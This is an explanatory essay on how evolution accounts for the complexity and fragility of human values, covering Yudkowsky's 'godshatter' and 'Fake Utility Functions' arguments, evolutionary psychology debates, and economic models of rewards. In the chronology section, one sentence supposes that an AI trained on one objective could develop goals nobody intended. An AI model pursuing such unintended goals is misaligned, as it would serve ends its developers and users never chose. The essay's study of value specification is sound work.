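# Evolution as the explanation for why human values are complex, fragmentary and fragile

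## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

The complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures what humans value and no simple principle generates it. Between about 2001 and 2014, it was a central idea among people who worried that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might do enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Its main author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attributed this complexity to evolution.

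The explanation starts from a question Yudkowsky raised in his November 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*: if natural selection built the human brain using a single criterion, how well gene variants spread, why is that criterion not what humans want? People happily have sex with contraception, and the brain doesn't check whether a pleasure will lead to children before granting it. Before the 20th century, nobody even had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, the technical name for that criterion.

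A creature that wanted reproductive success for its own sake is conceivable. In Yudkowsky's sketch, it would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets as soon as they became bad for it. Its grandmothers would mind the grandchildren until they used more resources than they contributed, and then kill themselves. It would not need to feel hunger, because knowing that the starving leave no descendants would be enough to make it eat. Humans, by contrast, love sugar, their children, music and learning, even where these no longer help them reproduce. This is because selection could only make small changes to animals that already learned from rewards, and could not rebuild them around an abstract idea. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." He calls these shards "godshatter", a word borrowed from a Vernor Vinge novel.

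### The terms

*Natural selection* is the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Foxes catch the slower rabbits, the faster ones have more young, and after enough generations most rabbits are fast. Nobody directs this process. The LessWrong entry *Adaptation Executors* calls evolution a "historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced. Survival matters only to the extent that it leads to offspring, so a rabbit with steel skin would lose out to ordinary rabbits if it bred one percent less.

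*Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well a gene variant spreads through its bearer's own offspring and through those of relatives likely to carry it. A woman's full sister has an even chance of sharing any given variant she carries, so a variant that moves her to feed her sister's children can spread even if she raises fewer of her own. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the rule that such a variant spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost, or *rb* > *c*. Giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more meets this condition, since ½ × 3 is greater than 1. Selection within a species acts on the variants that differ between its members, so the rule does not depend on overall genetic similarity, such as the 95 percent of genes that *Thou Art Godshatter* says humans share with chimpanzees.

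An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. The standard example is the taste for sugar, which Yudkowsky discussed in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, and a liking for sugar and fat steered people towards them. Calories are now cheap in rich countries and too many of them do harm, but human taste buds haven't changed, and ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any food that existed when they evolved. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described individual organisms as *adaptation-executers*, meaning that they run the mechanisms they inherited whether or not those mechanisms still help them reproduce. Here, a *drive* is an adaptation that is a motivation with its own object, such as hunger, curiosity or love of one's children.

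A *reward signal* is an internal signal, felt as pleasure or relief, that makes an animal or a program repeat what led to it. An apple tastes good, so a child goes back to the tree without needing to know anything about winter, stored fat or descendants.

The remaining terms come from decision theory. A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something wanted only because it leads to something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, also from November 2007, Yudkowsky gives the example of a brother who wants to save his sick sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. English uses "want" for both, but if the penicillin stopped working, he would stop wanting to give it to her, without regret.

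The difference can be made exact with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can be described as seeking the highest. Suppose the brother's function gives 1 to "sister lives" and 0 to "sister dies", and penicillin raises her chance of living from 30 to 90 percent. Giving it then has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3. The function has no entry for penicillin. The drug matters only because it changes her chance of living, so the brother would give a better drug instead if he had one.

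A utility function does not have to be simple. It can have a term for liberty, another for friendship and several hundred more. Yudkowsky conceded in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so describing people with one is an idealization that already introduces some error.

### The six steps

Using these terms, we can state the argument in six sentences. Yudkowsky never set it out in quite this form, but his December 2007 post *Fake Utility Functions* contains nearly all of it.

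1. Natural selection sorts gene variants by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans it produced nevertheless have many separate drives.
3. People want the objects of those drives for their own sake, and not as a means to fitness or to any other single end.
4. No short description therefore captures the whole of what people value.
5. A powerful machine that lacked part of that whole could produce a future with little or none of its worth, even if it had every other part right.
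6. Hence no goal that programmers write out by hand will do.

Steps 1 and 2 are evolutionary biology. Step 3 is part biology and part psychology, and Yudkowsky defends it partly with an example from ordinary life: a mother does not infer from some further aim that she should love her daughter, and that love is not a special case of her love for her husband.

Step 4 is a claim about information, which Yudkowsky states in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they have no pattern, so the program has to contain nearly the whole list. On this view, human values are much closer to the coin tosses than to the alternating digits, and *Fake Utility Functions*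 likens reducing them to a simple rule to compressing a large file to ten bits.

Step 5 is an ethical claim, because it ranks futures as better or worse, but it also assumes that the machine has a lot of power, since a thermostat with an incomplete grasp of human values does no harm. A standard example of a worse future, from the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, is one shaped by every human value except novelty, in which people might replay a single optimal experience forever. Step 6 is an engineering claim. Niceness takes "a lot of work to specify", according to an encyclopedia-style entry also called *Complexity of Value*, so the step doesn't need to assume that machines are hostile by nature.

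Someone could reject the argument at the points where it moves from one field to another. Having many drives does not by itself rule out a short description, since a list of two hundred drives fits on a few sheets of paper. Step 4 therefore also needs the drives themselves, or the way people trade them off, to be intricate. A critic can also accept that values are complicated and still doubt that a small omission would be disastrous. Step 4 can be supported without biology. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reach the same conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, mostly from moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics. Evolution adds a reason to expect the complexity in advance, and a reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found the one thing people really want.

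### Goals written by hand

According to *Fake Utility Functions*, ordinary people meet someone with a single great moral principle "every now and then". Yudkowsky met such people more often, and they offered their principle as the simple utility function that was all a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky took some of the blame, because early writings on "Friendly AI", the name for AI that reliably benefits people, had called a machine's top-level goal its "supergoal". The word only meant the goal from which other goals derive, but some readers took it as an invitation to find the grandest goal of all.

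One goal proposed for the machine was "complexity". When asked what would become of a mother's love for her children, its defenders answered that the machine would encourage the parent-child relationship because it is complex. Yudkowsky had two replies. The first was that a machine really searching for complexity would also look for things more complex than parents and children. The second was that people who recommend complexity because it will protect a mother's love evidently valued the love already. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters *because* it adds complexity, and would stop caring about it if it became simpler. "Maximize happiness" or any other one-line goal can be tested the same way, by checking whether its advocate uses the goal to justify other values or uses those values to justify the goal.

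One-line goals seemed worth proposing because people then expected advanced AI to have a distinct goal system that its programmers would fill in. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the proposal to "program the AI's goal system to want what we want" before the machine improves itself beyond human control. In a footnote, they specify that they mean a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, and they exclude the reinforcement learners of the day, whose only goal was to maximize expected reward.

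Programmers also could not count on the machine to interpret a vague goal as they meant it. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky observed that telling a processor to be a good chess player achieves nothing, because it contains no chess player to follow the instruction. Somebody has to build the chess-playing thoughts. By the same reasoning, a sentence such as "make people happy", the example in *What I Think, If Not Why*, cannot describe a Friendly AI's values. The sentence works between humans because the listener already has most of the values it leaves out.

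Some commenters on *Fake Utility Functions* disagreed. One suggested that AIs would need some sort of upbringing and might acquire morality as people do. Another thought the machine needed only the goal of interpreting instructions correctly, since it would then ask whenever it was unsure. The reply was that this goal only sounds simple, because interpreting an instruction correctly requires fully understanding the motives behind it. A third blamed the formalism, arguing that an agent maximizing a fixed utility function will never knowingly let anyone change it.

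Yudkowsky never planned to write out an AI's goals as a list. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) separates three problems: getting a particular decision right (content), building a machine that can learn what is right (acquisition), and building one that wants to learn it (structure). Yudkowsky thought only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI, and had little patience for "endless lists of proscriptions". So he used the claim that no hand-written goal will do to argue against other people's shortcuts and for having the machine obtain the content from humans. The philosopher Steve Petersen similarly concluded in *Machines learning values* (2020) that if values are too complex to program explicitly, the best hope may be a machine designed to learn them.

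### A short chronology

The argument came together over about a decade, and evolution did not have the same job in it throughout.

- **June 2001.** In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, evolution mainly explains why an AI would *lack* certain human traits. Retaliation and selfishness are adaptations, and complex adaptations do not appear in source code unless someone puts them there. The complexity of human moral judgement is present in the document but in the background.
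- **May 2004.** *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* brings it forward. Against proposals for "Four Great Moral Principles" Yudkowsky sets the "hundreds of drives in human psychology": ten commandments might at best carry over the first ten components of a human utility function, and everything from the eleventh to the 245th would be lost. The alternative on offer is a machine that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.
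- **November 2007 to January 2009.** The blog posts supply the full evolutionary account. *Adaptation-Executers* appeared on 11 November 2007 and *Fake Utility Functions* on 6 December. Yudkowsky had planned the December post for 31 October, and admitted in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* to having spent the intervening month on prerequisites. "Value is Fragile", which gave the fifth step its usual name, followed in January 2009.
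- **2011.** Yudkowsky took the case to an academic conference on artificial general intelligence in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short form of a paper whose longer title states the thesis outright: *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.
- **2012.** Muehlhauser and Helm published their chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume from the academic publisher Springer.
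- **2014.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the problem of giving a machine human values to a much wider readership.

This argument uses evolution to explain why human values, which a machine ought to serve, are so hard to write down. Writers on AI risk later also used evolution as a precedent. Selection on genetic fitness produced minds that care about other things, so training an AI on one objective may produce a mind with goals nobody intended.

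## Why natural selection gave humans many drives instead of one goal

Yudkowsky's explanation of why selection did not make humans care about fitness draws heavily on evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a collection of adaptations. The term "adaptation-executer" and much of the reasoning come from Tooby and Cosmides's *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992).

That chapter, which is not about the dangers of AI, is partly a reply to other evolutionary researchers, who compared how many children people had and expected present-day behaviour to maximize fitness. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested in 1988 that the variety of social life within a species reflects a single underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. If Dunbar was right, humans have one goal, and the evolutionary explanation for the complexity of human values fails.

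### From one criterion to many rewards

Natural selection works on designs, over generations. A variant spreads when the animals that carry it leave more offspring on average than the animals that don't. The anthropologist Donald Symons stresses "on average" in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), because he treats fitness as a property of a design, distinct from the number of children one individual happens to have. An individual's genes are settled at conception, so selection can't adjust its behaviour to suit a choice it faces later. Whatever guides the individual at that moment is a mechanism it inherited.

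Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who regards people as fitness-maximizers will ask how salting the eggs increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what liking for salt, if any, she inherited, and how it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Their question has an answer even if the salt has no effect on Susan's reproduction or harms it, whereas the researcher has to assume that it helps.

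Reproducing also involves many separate tasks. A human who leaves descendants has usually had to get help from parents, learn a language, remember where things are and read an opponent's body language. A single task can also require several smaller ones. To help relatives as Hamilton's rule (*rb* > *c*) favours, an animal has to tell kin from strangers, and siblings from cousins, because siblings are four times as closely related. It also has to estimate the cost of helping and the benefit to the relative. An animal with only the instruction "follow Hamilton's rule" would not know how to do any of this.

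Animals have mechanisms that respond to things close at hand. A newborn herring gull pecks at a red dot on its mother's beak, and the peck makes her bring up food. Neither bird needs any notion of nutrition or descendants. If the chick doesn't peck or the mother doesn't respond, the chick starves, and a genetic variant that caused the failure dies with it. Tooby and Cosmides think that some human mechanisms do pursue goals, but only local ones, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They call these proximate goals, and say that surely no mechanism represents fitness itself as a goal.

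A fixed response like the gull's doesn't help when the facts change within a lifetime, because genes can't record which tree has nuts this year. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, selection instead produced reward learning, in which genes determine what feels good and the animal learns what leads to it. A reward works only if it correlates with reproduction in the long run and arrives soon after the behaviour that earned it. Reproduction itself comes too late to serve as the reward. A squirrel that eats a nut in autumn fathers young months later, too late to learn from the result. Calories, warmth and a rival's retreat come at once, so each can have its own reward. Yudkowsky also lists building nests, helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming alliances and arguing persuasively. Other researchers have made the same point with mathematical models and simulations.

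General planning evolved much later. By the time human ancestors could reason about many kinds of distant consequences, these rewards already drove their behavior, and the small change available was to use the new ability to get more of them. A human engineer would have started again, giving the animal the single goal of fitness and turning everything the old rewards stood for into beliefs, such as "fatty food usually helps". The animal could then drop a belief once it stopped being true.

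Natural selection can't redesign an animal from scratch. Tooby and Cosmides compare an evolving lineage to a ship that is always at sea, so its crew has to replace it plank by plank without sinking it. An animal that lost its hunger before it had a reliable plan for eating would starve, however good the finished design might have been. Selection can also only act on variants that happen to arise, and a solution that would be obvious to an engineer may not be among them. It doesn't favour simplicity either, since a helpful modification will spread even if it makes the whole more complicated. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected psychologists to find "a complex pluralism of mechanisms" and no equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

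Yudkowsky attributes humans' many drives to evolution being "stupid in an absolute sense", which is a little misleading. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the same blind process built the eye, and that it has usually produced better machinery than human engineers can, because it isn't limited by a designer's intelligence. The two descriptions are compatible if selection is very good at improving parts and very bad at replacing the overall design. In that case, having many drives is not a sign of poor work, since each drive may fit the task it evolved for extremely well.

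The step about planning leaves a gap. If planning serves the existing rewards, perhaps people want only reward, and sugar, friendship and music are different ways to get it. Someone who believes that everybody pursues only pleasure could accept the whole causal story, because it explains only why many different things are rewarding. The third step of the argument is that people want those things for their own sake, and the evidence for it has to come from what people choose.

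### Sugar, tobacco and childhood companions

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* describes how a taste for sugar could spread. One ancestor after another likes sugar, eats an apple and reproduces, until everyone has the gene variant behind the taste after an illustrative 2,763 generations. The variant provides a molecular sensor connected to reward circuitry. The sensor helps the eater get food only by making them want more food like what they just ate.

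A person with that sensor who can plan and lives near a shop might want chocolate, think of a way to get it, eat it, put on weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. This is the reverse of the pattern that produced the sensor. Overeating became a common problem too recently for selection to have changed the sensor much.

People like chocolate because their taste sensors respond to certain features of food, and chocolate has them. They don't ask what would have worked for a hunter-gatherer, who had no chocolate to make decisions about. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is not quite right to say that people do whatever would have spread their genes in the Stone Age. Taste can also fail to detect what a food lacks. Bread is missing micronutrients that leaves and nuts reliably supplied, but people eat it without noticing. Ancestors who never ran short of those nutrients had no use for a taste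 that detected them, so human appetites reflect what used to be scarce more than what the body needs.

Symons reports a case in which people put far more effort into a reward of this kind. The Efe are hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, and traders and villagers had only recently introduced them to tobacco and cannabis. According to a 1985 thesis by R. C. Bailey, about half the men and a third of the women smoked, and smoking obviously damaged their health. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Men who smoked heavily passed up chances to earn food and goods. Wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives, and men who smoked tended to have less wealth. These correlations do not prove that smoking kept any man from obtaining a wife, but they make it hard to believe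 that the smokers were pursuing reproduction by some hidden route. Symons complained that the researchers on the other side would look for such a route anyway.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) discusses people's attraction to sugar and tobacco, and also their sexual aversion to close relatives. The aversion shows even more clearly that a mechanism can work without representing its function. Children of close relatives may inherit the same harmful recessive variant from both parents, and they may be more vulnerable to disease. Ancestral hunter-gatherers lived close enough to their relatives for this to be a real danger. Nobody can perceive genetic relatedness directly, but children who spent their first years in close company were usually siblings. The mechanism behind the aversion, named after the anthropologist Edward Westermarck, appears to use that cue. Long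 intimate contact in early childhood reduces sexual interest later on.

On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from the earliest age. As adults they showed little sexual interest in each other, although they were suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides cite a similar finding about couples in which one spouse had been adopted into the other's family as a small child. These spouses felt a distaste for sex with each other. The kibbutz finding alone might be explained by an unspoken custom of treating children from one nursery as brothers and sisters. The second finding counts against that explanation, because a family whose adopted child marries one of its own children has no rule against the match.

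Children raised together on a kibbutz presumably knew that they were not siblings, but they still felt a sexual aversion to one another. Someone who avoided inbreeding only in order to have healthy descendants would have had no reason to rule out these partners. The kibbutz children had instead inherited a lack of sexual interest in anyone they grew up with, which used to prevent inbreeding because those people were usually siblings.

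Tooby and Cosmides add that whether the avoidance helps or harms anyone's reproduction today is irrelevant to explaining it. A researcher could always invent a benefit, such as that people prefer strangers as mates because strangers are easier to deceive than someone who has known them since infancy. Such accounts are so easy to invent that they are hardly evidence for anything.

### Could any mind aim at fitness?

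Yudkowsky and his sources disagree about whether a mind could be built with the general goal of maximizing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides write that goals such as "maximize your fitness" are probably impossible to build into any computational system, though in that passage they support the claim only by citing other work. Symons goes further, arguing that the mind could not be a general fitness-maximizer "even in theory". He credits the argument to Cosmides and Tooby's *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987) and illustrates it with a chess program that consists only of the rule "win".

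Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a creature that planned only for reproduction is possible in principle, but that evolution was too limited to make one. A common objection is that such a creature would lack curiosity, because it would investigate only where it saw a reason to and would miss every discovery that gave no advance sign of being valuable. Yudkowsky replies that the creature could learn that investigating without a specific reason is often useful, and would then do it. Human curiosity reflects the same fact, since it exists because ancestors who investigated in that way left more descendants.

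The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A chess program containing nothing but "win" could not make a move. Working chess programs combine the aim of winning with the rules of the game, a method of searching through moves and a way to score positions. So the chess example shows that a design needs more than an aim, but it doesn't rule out including the aim. Yudkowsky agrees that an aim alone is not enough. He argues that a creature told only to maximize inclusive fitness would "fall flat on its face", because biologists themselves only worked out matters such as costly signalling in the last century. The creature would have to be born knowing a great deal about what leads to reproduction.

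It remains disputed whether all this knowledge could take the form of beliefs serving one goal or has to come as separate motives. Much of the evidence in the 1992 chapter doesn't bear on that question. Tooby and Cosmides argue, for instance, that a visual system cannot recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image unless it assumes certain regularities in the world. They also report that ten-week-old infants already expect objects to be solid and continuous. These are good reasons to think that minds need a lot of built-in knowledge, but not yet that they need many goals. Tooby and Cosmides say that they focused more on "knowledge" mechanisms than on "value" mechanisms for convenience of exposition.

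The argument for the complexity of value needs only Yudkowsky's weaker version, because its second step is about the humans who exist. It is enough that selection did not turn them into fitness planners. The stronger version would also cause trouble later. People who worried about machines with one-line goals assumed that a machine could pursue a single simple goal without limit, and that worry would lose much of its force if no computational system could have a single abstract goal. A defender of Tooby and Cosmides could reply that fitness is an unusually awkward goal, because its results take generations to appear, and that nothing follows about other goals. Even so, the argument is better off without the impossibility claim, since it doesn't need it.

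Yudkowsky accepts the weaker version, that the many drives are an accident of history. He suggests that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximizers, and mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about an intelligent species whose members became obsessed with outreproducing each other after too long under selection.

One reader of *Adaptation-Executers* argued that selection already strongly favors creatures that actively maximize their fitness, since they will by definition have more of it. But this is true only of creatures that plan well. A creature that aimed at fitness with a poor grasp of biology would lose to a rival that simply liked food, sex and its own children. Any gradual evolution from reward-driven animals to competent fitness planners would therefore seem to pass through a long stretch of incompetent ones. Symons's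 point about the chess program is useful to Yudkowsky after all, because it gives a reason why selection would not have produced fitness planners this way, even if they are possible.

### Fitness-seeking under another name

Another commenter rejected the distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness. The commenter argued that organisms maximize their *expected* fitness by executing adaptations, just as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, tries to win by executing instructions. On this view, a person in a modern city who eats too much sugar has outdated built-in expectations but is still a maximizer, in the same way that Deep Blue is still trying to win in the games it loses.

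An explanation of why a mechanism exists is compatible with an explanation of how it works, and biologists have good reasons to describe animals as if they were trying to leave descendants. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this description can be a helpful shortcut, but they object when people forget that it is one. Because selection and some brain mechanisms both involve feedback, it is easy to confuse the two and attribute evolution's supposed goal to the organism.

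The comparison with Deep Blue fails because humans think about food, status and lovers, not their expected fitness. Deep Blue, as other readers replied, does score its position and look for moves that improve the score. If the defender says that "expected fitness" refers only to a pattern in behaviour, not to a calculation inside the person, then some behaviour should be inconsistent with that pattern. If even people who deliberately have no children count as maximizing their expected fitness, the theory is compatible with anything they might do.

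A more direct test is to correct the expectation and see whether the behaviour changes. A maximizer with a false belief will change its behaviour when it learns the truth, just as the brother in the earlier example stops wanting penicillin once it no longer works. People who use contraception already know what it does. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they know they could. They know this because some couples of ordinary means have very large families, and few people want to copy them.

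Defenders can reply that a small family may be the better reproductive strategy, since parents who put everything into two children might end up with more grandchildren than parents who spread the same resources over eight. This is a fair objection to simply counting children, and Symons's observation does not refute it. But the reply does not explain why some people choose to have no children and give no special help to their relatives' children either. It also shifts the question slightly, from what people want to what their choices happen to bring about.

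The complexity of value concerns what people want. A well-meaning benefactor who took literally the description of people as pursuing reproductive fitness would offer a woman as many surviving descendants as possible, through egg donation if necessary, and would see no loss in taking away her music and her friends. If she objects, the description has left out what she values, however useful it may be to a biologist.

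### Does the story require a mind made of modules?

Tooby and Cosmides are known for claiming that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms, or modules, each evolved for its own problem. This claim is stronger than any used so far, and many critics dispute it. If the causal explanation depended on it, that explanation would be open to the same objections.

In *Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher of biology Lloyd (1999) examined the best-known experiments offered as evidence for the field, which use a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Subjects get four cards and a rule of the form "if *p*, then *q*", and have to turn over the cards that could show the rule to be false. The right choices are *p* and not-*q*. People usually miss not-*q* when the rule uses abstract letters, but do much better when it is "if you are to drink alcohol, then you must be over eighteen". Cosmides explained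 the improvement by an evolved procedure for detecting cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people use general learning abilities to pick up rules about permission and obligation from everyday life.

In Lloyd's view, the experiments could not decide between the two explanations. Some permission rules set a condition without requiring anyone to give anything up, such as the rule that you may give blood if you are HIV-negative. Later experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that subjects did well when they took the viewpoint of someone who could be cheated. Lloyd accepts that this supports part of Cosmides's idea about cheating, but not her account of where the ability came from. That account relied on the premise that selection would have produced special-purpose procedures.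 Lloyd replies that the papers cited for this premise simply assume that the problems stayed fixed, that selection on them was strong and that each had only one solution. An evolved but flexible capacity to learn about social life would be just as good an explanation. Lloyd accepts evolutionary approaches to psychology in general but rejects the claim that evolutionary biology supports only modules.

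Most of this doesn't affect the causal story, because Lloyd criticizes a theory of how people *reason*, and the causal story is about what they *want*. A mind could have one general method of learning, one general method of planning and a set of inborn rewards, without any specialized modules for reasoning. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes something close to that, with a planner that works across every kind of subject and only the rewards separate. Lloyd also notes that Tooby and Cosmides themselves present specialized mechanisms as additions to general ones, not replacements.

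However, part of Lloyd's criticism applies to every reward in Yudkowsky's list. Cosmides wrote of *perceived* costs and benefits, and Lloyd pointed out that selection could act on these only if what people perceived as a benefit tended to increase their reproduction. It is easy to believe that the pleasure of eating sugar met this condition, and Hamilton's rule gives a reason to think that the pleasure of helping siblings did too. But the essay offers no evidence that a love of elegance or of Bach ever went along with having more children.

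Such tastes may be by-products of useful traits without being useful themselves. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this possibility famous in 1979. Tooby and Cosmides accept it and give the example of bones, which are white only because the calcium salts that make them hard happen to be white. Lloyd complains that evolutionary psychologists acknowledge by-products but then treat every interesting trait as an adaptation. If the love of music is a by-product, Yudkowsky was wrong to match every pleasure with an ancient reward. But people would still want music for its own sake, and that want would be even harder to derive from fitness.

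It is less clear how many inborn rewards humans have. Dunbar suspected that there were fewer than ten universal human traits, and that they probably corresponded to a few needs such as warmth, food and procreation. Yudkowsky gave much larger numbers, "hundreds of drives" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and a thousand shards of desire in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Every step of the causal story would fit a short list of rewards as well as a long one, if most of the variety in human values came from learning within a lifetime. The story therefore gives good reason to believe that selection left humans with more than one goal, but much less reason to believe that it left them with hundreds.

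## Models and simulations of rewards that differ from fitness

Yudkowsky attributed humans' many drives to evolution's inability to start again with a better design. Most economists and computer scientists who have studied the question with mathematics and simulations give a different reason. An animal that knows too little about what leads to descendants, or cannot plan far enough ahead, will leave more descendants if it also wants things like food and novelty. A competent designer who had to work within those limits would therefore give the animal those wants too.

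### Pleasure as a correction for mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, modelled an agent that makes a single decision: whether to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one situation to the next. The agent never sees them, but it receives a noisy signal about each and turns every signal into an estimate by the same rule.

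Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. The act of accepting may also give it some utility *y*, whatever happens afterwards. Let Δ be the true difference *p* − *q*, and δ the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent accepts when *y* + δ is greater than 0. Selection favours the value of *y* with which agents succeed most often, and this value satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

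The agent is undecided when δ = −*y*, and the formula requires that accepting and rejecting actually be equally good on average in those cases. If the agent's estimates are already right in such cases, the best *y* is 0, and the agent does best by caring only about success.

Here is an invented example that uses offspring instead of probabilities. Suppose that in ancestral conditions a fruit added 0.05 on average to an animal's expected number of offspring, but the animal estimates the gain at only 0.02. A pleasure worth 0.03 would correct the error. If the risk of climbing to the fruit lowers expected offspring by 0.04, an animal without the pleasure stays on the ground, because 0.02 is less than 0.04. With the pleasure, it values the fruit at 0.05, so it climbs and gains 0.01 expected offspring. It still refuses a climb that lowers expected offspring by 0.06, because that is more than the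 fruit adds.

The pleasure is smaller than the value of the fruit because it only has to make up for what the animal doesn't understand. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an agent doesn't need to enjoy courtship if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex.

Subtraction works only because this animal is always wrong by the same amount. Samuelson and Swinkels also consider an agent for which the true difference averages *a* + *b*δ, and the best correction is then *a*/*b*. In the fruit example, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 1. If *b* were 0.5, a change in the animal's estimate would reflect a change only half as large in the true difference, and the best pleasure would double to 0.06. As *b* approaches zero, the animal's estimate becomes worthless and the best correction grows large enough to override it. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest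 that this is because our ancestors hardly ever had reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

An animal can also overrate an option on average and still do best with an extra push from pleasure towards it. Take *a* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.5 again, and suppose the animal's estimates average 0.2. The option is then worth 0.13 on average. When the animal's estimate is as high as 0.2, it accepts with or without the push. The push changes only close decisions, and in those the animal underrates the option. The strength of a drive is therefore a poor guide to how much its object helped our ancestors.

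Selection could in principle have improved the agent's beliefs instead. The model rules this out by making the agent use one rule for all signals. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that without some such limit the problem is trivial, because selection could give the agent correct beliefs and make it care only about success. They defend the limit by comparing two kinds of mutation. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the way carrots affect the number of offspring. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it affects would require far more changes. They estimate that describing basic grammar takes a couple of dozen pages, while describing even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would take thousands.

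Knowing one side of a decision perfectly is not enough either. In another of their examples, the agent knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it accepts, but its signal about rejecting is useless. Rejecting succeeds one time in three, and the best *y* is then 1/3.

### Wants that depend on what is in view

The same model can explain some odder features of human wants. Suppose a hunter knows a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about whether it is safe to skip a meal, since a famine can follow many years of plenty. If the utility of a steak is fixed at a high value, the hunter will go out on days when hunting is too dangerous. If it is fixed at a low value, the hunter may leave available food uneaten.

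Samuelson and Swinkels show that a different arrangement does better. The agent gets moderate pleasure from eating a steak and feels worse if it passes up one that is in front of it. In one of their numerical cases, the best values are 1/8 for taking the option and −1/4 for passing it up when it is in view, so the total incentive to accept is 3/8 when the option is in view and 1/8 when it is not.

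People who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner are familiar with the inner conflict that results. Samuelson and Swinkels insist that this conflict is not an evolutionary error, nor just a mismatch between modern life and the environment in which humans evolved. The model also gives some support to the fourth step of the argument for complexity, which requires that people trade off their wants in intricate ways, because how much an agent in the model wants a steak depends on whether it can see one.

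Fear is another example. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp whose snakes kill one visitor in 1,000, while the other 999 notice nothing. They compare it with a mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will probably get sick, learn and survive. Someone who is wrong about the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake kills them. It is therefore useful to have a fear of snakes that persists even after someone says these particular snakes are harmless.

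### Too few children to learn from

An animal that had no beliefs about what leads to offspring, and learned only by trying things and counting its young, would have too small a sample, according to Samuelson and Swinkels. A utility function can solve this problem. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) studied individuals that have to learn which of several gambles is best without knowing the odds. Robson found that they can adapt quickly to any odds if they have a utility function based on the offspring each outcome can be expected to produce.

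Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the difficulty with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these odds. An individual tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, or chooses by coin toss if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. The individual therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

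An individual born with a preference for A always chooses it and averages 5/3 offspring, or about 1.67. The experimenter averages about 1.56 after its trial. If every generation faced the same choice, the type born with the preference would have about 30 times as many descendants as the experimenting type after 50 generations.

More trials would reduce the error, but a couple in a stable population has only about two surviving children. The same couple eats thousands of meals, so a person who enjoys the right nutrients can learn within weeks where to find them. The taste for those nutrients is inherited, and it reflects how they affected reproduction over many generations of ancestors.

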